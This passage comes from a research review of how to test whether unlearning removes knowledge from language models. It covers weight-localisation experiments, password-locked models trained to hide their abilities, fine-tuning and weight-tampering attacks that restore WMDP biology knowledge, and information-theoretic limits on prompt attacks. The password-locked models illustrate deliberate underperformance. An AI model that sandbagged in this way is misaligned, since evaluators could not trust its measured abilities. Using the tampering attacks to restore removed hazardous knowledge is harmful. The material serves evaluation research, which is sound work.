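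The researchers continued training two open OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Training on text about a group could change only that group's 5% of the eligible weights, chosen at random, while training on ordinary text could change all the eligible weights. The task was then to make the models forget the people in three groups while remembering those in the other three. The details to forget were email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driving licence numbers that the models had demonstrably memorised.

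After unlearning, Boglioni and colleagues scored each weight by how much it had changed, or by whether it had moved back towards its earlier value. Their measure of precision is another AUC, the probability that a weight assigned to the people to be forgotten scores higher than one that isn't. A method that changes weights indiscriminately gets 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored 0.515. AlphaEdit and MemFlex did no better, although both are meant to target the relevant weights. When the team gave a simple gradient method the list of correct weights, it scored 0.915.

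SimNPO suppressed the email addresses almost as well as the method with the list, so tests of the model's answers could hardly distinguish the two. The difference appeared after further training on the details of other people, who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. Boglioni and colleagues then asked each model 200 times for each of 100 forgotten addresses and counted an address as leaked if the model gave it even once. The models treated with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the addresses, the model treated with SimNPO leaked fewer, and the model treated with the method with the list leaked the fewest.

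This design partly addresses the worry that retraining supplies the answers. Email addresses are fairly predictable, so training on other people's addresses might help a model guess. But all the models had the same extra training, so guessing should have helped them about equally. The additional leaks from AlphaEdit and MemFlex must largely have come from information those models still held.

The link between precision and lasting removal is less certain. For phone and licence numbers, which are much harder to guess, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the method with the list. After MemFlex, the larger model leaked no phone numbers, an exception the team does not explain. An imprecise method can apparently resist this particular attack, and a precise one could still change the right weights in a way that hides a fact without removing it. Boglioni and colleagues also accept that ordinary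 training may not store a memory in any small set of weights, in which case there would be no list of weights to target.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

Researchers can easily plant facts about invented people in a model, but to test whether fine-tuning can reveal an ability, such as writing programs, they need a model that has the ability and doesn't show it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password gives the model's true level, and they measured how close to that level further training could bring the model without the password.

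With good example solutions, the models recovered nearly all their hidden performance in programming and mathematics, usually after very few examples. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries little information. Training on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and training on programming or mathematics helped restore the other subject. This transfer, in models known to have had the ability all along, supports the reasoning behind Deeb and Roger's split, in which training on some facts brings back others.

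Recovery fell short in several cases:

- When models had to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, they never reached their level with the password, however many examples they had. The examples were probably too unlike anything the models would write themselves.
- Examples from a weaker model brought performance above that model's own level, but often left it well below the true one.
- When the team had no examples and could only reward correct answers, success depended on the starting point. In mathematics, the locked models solved so few problems that there was little to reward.
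- Training on a subject outside the locked ones was not very effective.

A test that fails under such conditions would make a skilled model look unskilled. Greenblatt and colleagues note that developers run the same risk when they evaluate a strong new model with examples written by an older one.

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues continued this work in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), using models whose hidden abilities were harder to elicit. Prompting still brought out the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning did so on a programming task.

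These models are easier to test than most real ones because they were trained to hide the ability with a simple rule, which further training can undo. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models that had hidden the ability since the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to recover it. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) warns that success on a model whose hidden ability is easy to recover reflects the weakness of the model more than the strength of the test. Researchers can also underrate a test that recovers nothing, since that result may be right if the training meant to hide the ability damaged it.

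### Eleven tests on the same models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared tests on models that had gone through real unlearning. They applied eight methods to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, using the biology part of WMDP, and saved eight versions from each. With one public model, that made 65. They put each through 11 tests. Five searched for effective prompts, and six altered the model's activations or weights. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, for the best version from each method:

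| Model | Before the tests | Best prompt test | Best test that alters the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

The circuit-breaking model scored close to chance when tested only with prompts, but almost as well as the original model after a change to its weights. Circuit breaking scored best of the eight methods on a measure that combines low WMDP accuracy with intact general ability, so this measure also failed to reveal the retained capability.

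The original model, in the first row of the table, serves as a control. It had lost no knowledge, but the best prompt test still raised its accuracy by five points. A gain of that size on an unlearned model may therefore come from a prompt that helps it answer questions, rather than from recovered knowledge. TAR's low score after the tests is weak evidence that it removed the knowledge, because the model had also lost much of its fluency.

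Che and colleagues claim that changing a model's weights gives a conservative estimate of what prompts can extract, meaning one more likely to be too high than too low. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt tests. They then checked the claim against a prompt test that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat that test on 60 of the 65 models.

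This pattern is strong, but the five exceptions show that it doesn't always hold. All 65 models also come from the same original, and most are successive versions of one another, so they are not 65 independent cases. The estimate can also be much too high, because fine-tuning might restore 66% accuracy even if no prompt could. The result after fine-tuning directly measures the risk for a model that people can download, but it is a cautious upper estimate for one that stays on its developer's servers.

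*Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*, a 2024 workshop paper by Che, Casper and colleagues, reported that 50 steps of fine-tuning could undo the best unlearning methods. The later version lowers that number to 16 steps.

### Whether a test can teach the answers

Some of these tests trained the models on biology papers, so the models may have learned the answers during the test. Feng and colleagues raise this objection and argue that current evaluations of unlearning are inconclusive. Their experiment with multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors suggested that retraining can help a model answer questions about people it has never read about. They argue that a prompt can also supply answers.

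Their example is an attack in which a computer searches for a string of 100 tokens to place before every question. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry about

$$100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx 1{,}500\ \text{bits}.$$

Identifying the right option out of four takes 2 bits, so the answers to 55% of some 1,300 biology questions take about 1,430 bits. The string is therefore long enough, in principle, to contain every answer that the attack seemed to recover.

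To show that this could happen, they overtrained a small Llama model on the test questions, used it to find a string, and placed that string before the questions given to an ordinary copy. The copy's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. In another comparison, a string brought accuracy to 53.9% when the model had to choose a letter, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer.

The calculation shows only what a string could hold. The attack searched with fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits. Any information about the other questions would have had to come indirectly from the models used in the search, which is possible. Part of the rise in the small Llama model's score also has a simpler explanation. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option would score 46% on these questions, so a string could raise the model's score a good deal just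 by changing how it chose among options. The low accuracy on written answers fits this explanation. Either way, the result supports Feng and colleagues' main point that a higher score after an attack need not mean recovered knowledge.

Che and colleagues required each prompt in their tests to work on any question, which they take as a sign that it draws out an ability rather than forcing particular answers. Feng and colleagues' calculation weakens that argument for long strings, but it leaves the evidence from fine-tuning on small amounts of other material largely intact. They cite an experiment by Łucki and others in which training on five examples from the retain set raised an RMU model's accuracy from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. That is a gain of about 400 correct answers, far more than five examples could teach.

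A more general way to check whether a test teaches the answers is to run it on a control model that lacks the knowledge. If the test teaches the answers, the control should learn them too. Dorna and colleagues use the retrained reference as the control when they test relearning, and LACUNA uses the method with the list of weights in a similar way. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were also such a control, and they improved far more slowly than the circuit-breaking models when trained on the domain.

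Feng and colleagues recommend that testers state how much information a test could have added and report results in several answer formats. They also suggest using tests of memorisation as a strict standard. One of these, the adversarial compression ratio, divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. If the shortest prompt for a forty-token text is eight tokens long, the ratio is 5, and the prompt is too short to have contained the text. A high ratio is strong evidence that the text is still in the model, but a low ratio is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because a model can know a fact without having memorised any sentence that states it.

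The answer format also matters. When Feng and colleagues used short prompts to elicit answers to WMDP questions, NPO reduced the success rate when the model chose a letter but tended to increase it when the model wrote out the answer. A tester who reported only one format could therefore call NPO a success or a failure, depending on the format.

### Why success and failure carry different weight

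Suppose a test recovers knowledge from 80% of the models that still have it, and seems to recover it from 5% of the models that never had it. Both success and failure are then informative. A tester who starts out thinking that a model is equally likely to have the knowledge or never to have had it should be about 94% sure that it has the knowledge if the test succeeds, and about 17% sure if the test fails.

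The 5% is more trustworthy than the 80%, because researchers can estimate it by running the test on models that never had the knowledge. The 80% depends on how a model hides what it knows. Password-locked models hide an ability in one way, and there may be many others that nobody has built. If the test works on only 30% of the models that hide knowledge in some other way, a success still makes the tester about 86% sure that the knowledge remains, but a failure only lowers that figure from 50% to 42%.

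Greenblatt and colleagues similarly count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, the prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional, but it can't include a dictionary. One such prompt is enough to show that the model has the capability, but showing that it doesn't would require ruling out every untried prompt.

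A correct answer is stronger evidence of retained knowledge when the model is less likely to have guessed it. If an unlearned model gives Mara Quintel's full phone number, and nothing in the test contained it, that one answer is enough to show that the model retained the number. A single correct answer to a four-option question proves nothing, and even a rise of several points over hundreds of questions needs a control, as the gain in Che and colleagues' original model shows.

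A test's failure to recover knowledge is stronger evidence that the knowledge is gone if the same test has succeeded on a model that underwent the same unlearning method and is known to have kept the knowledge. The evidence is also stronger if tests that work in different ways all fail, and if the unlearned model and the reference model respond similarly to further training. The unlearned model must also still work, because the tests might fail on a model that struggles to write fluently even if it kept the knowledge. This matters for interpreting the result for TAR, whose model scored no more than 36% under any of the 11 tests.
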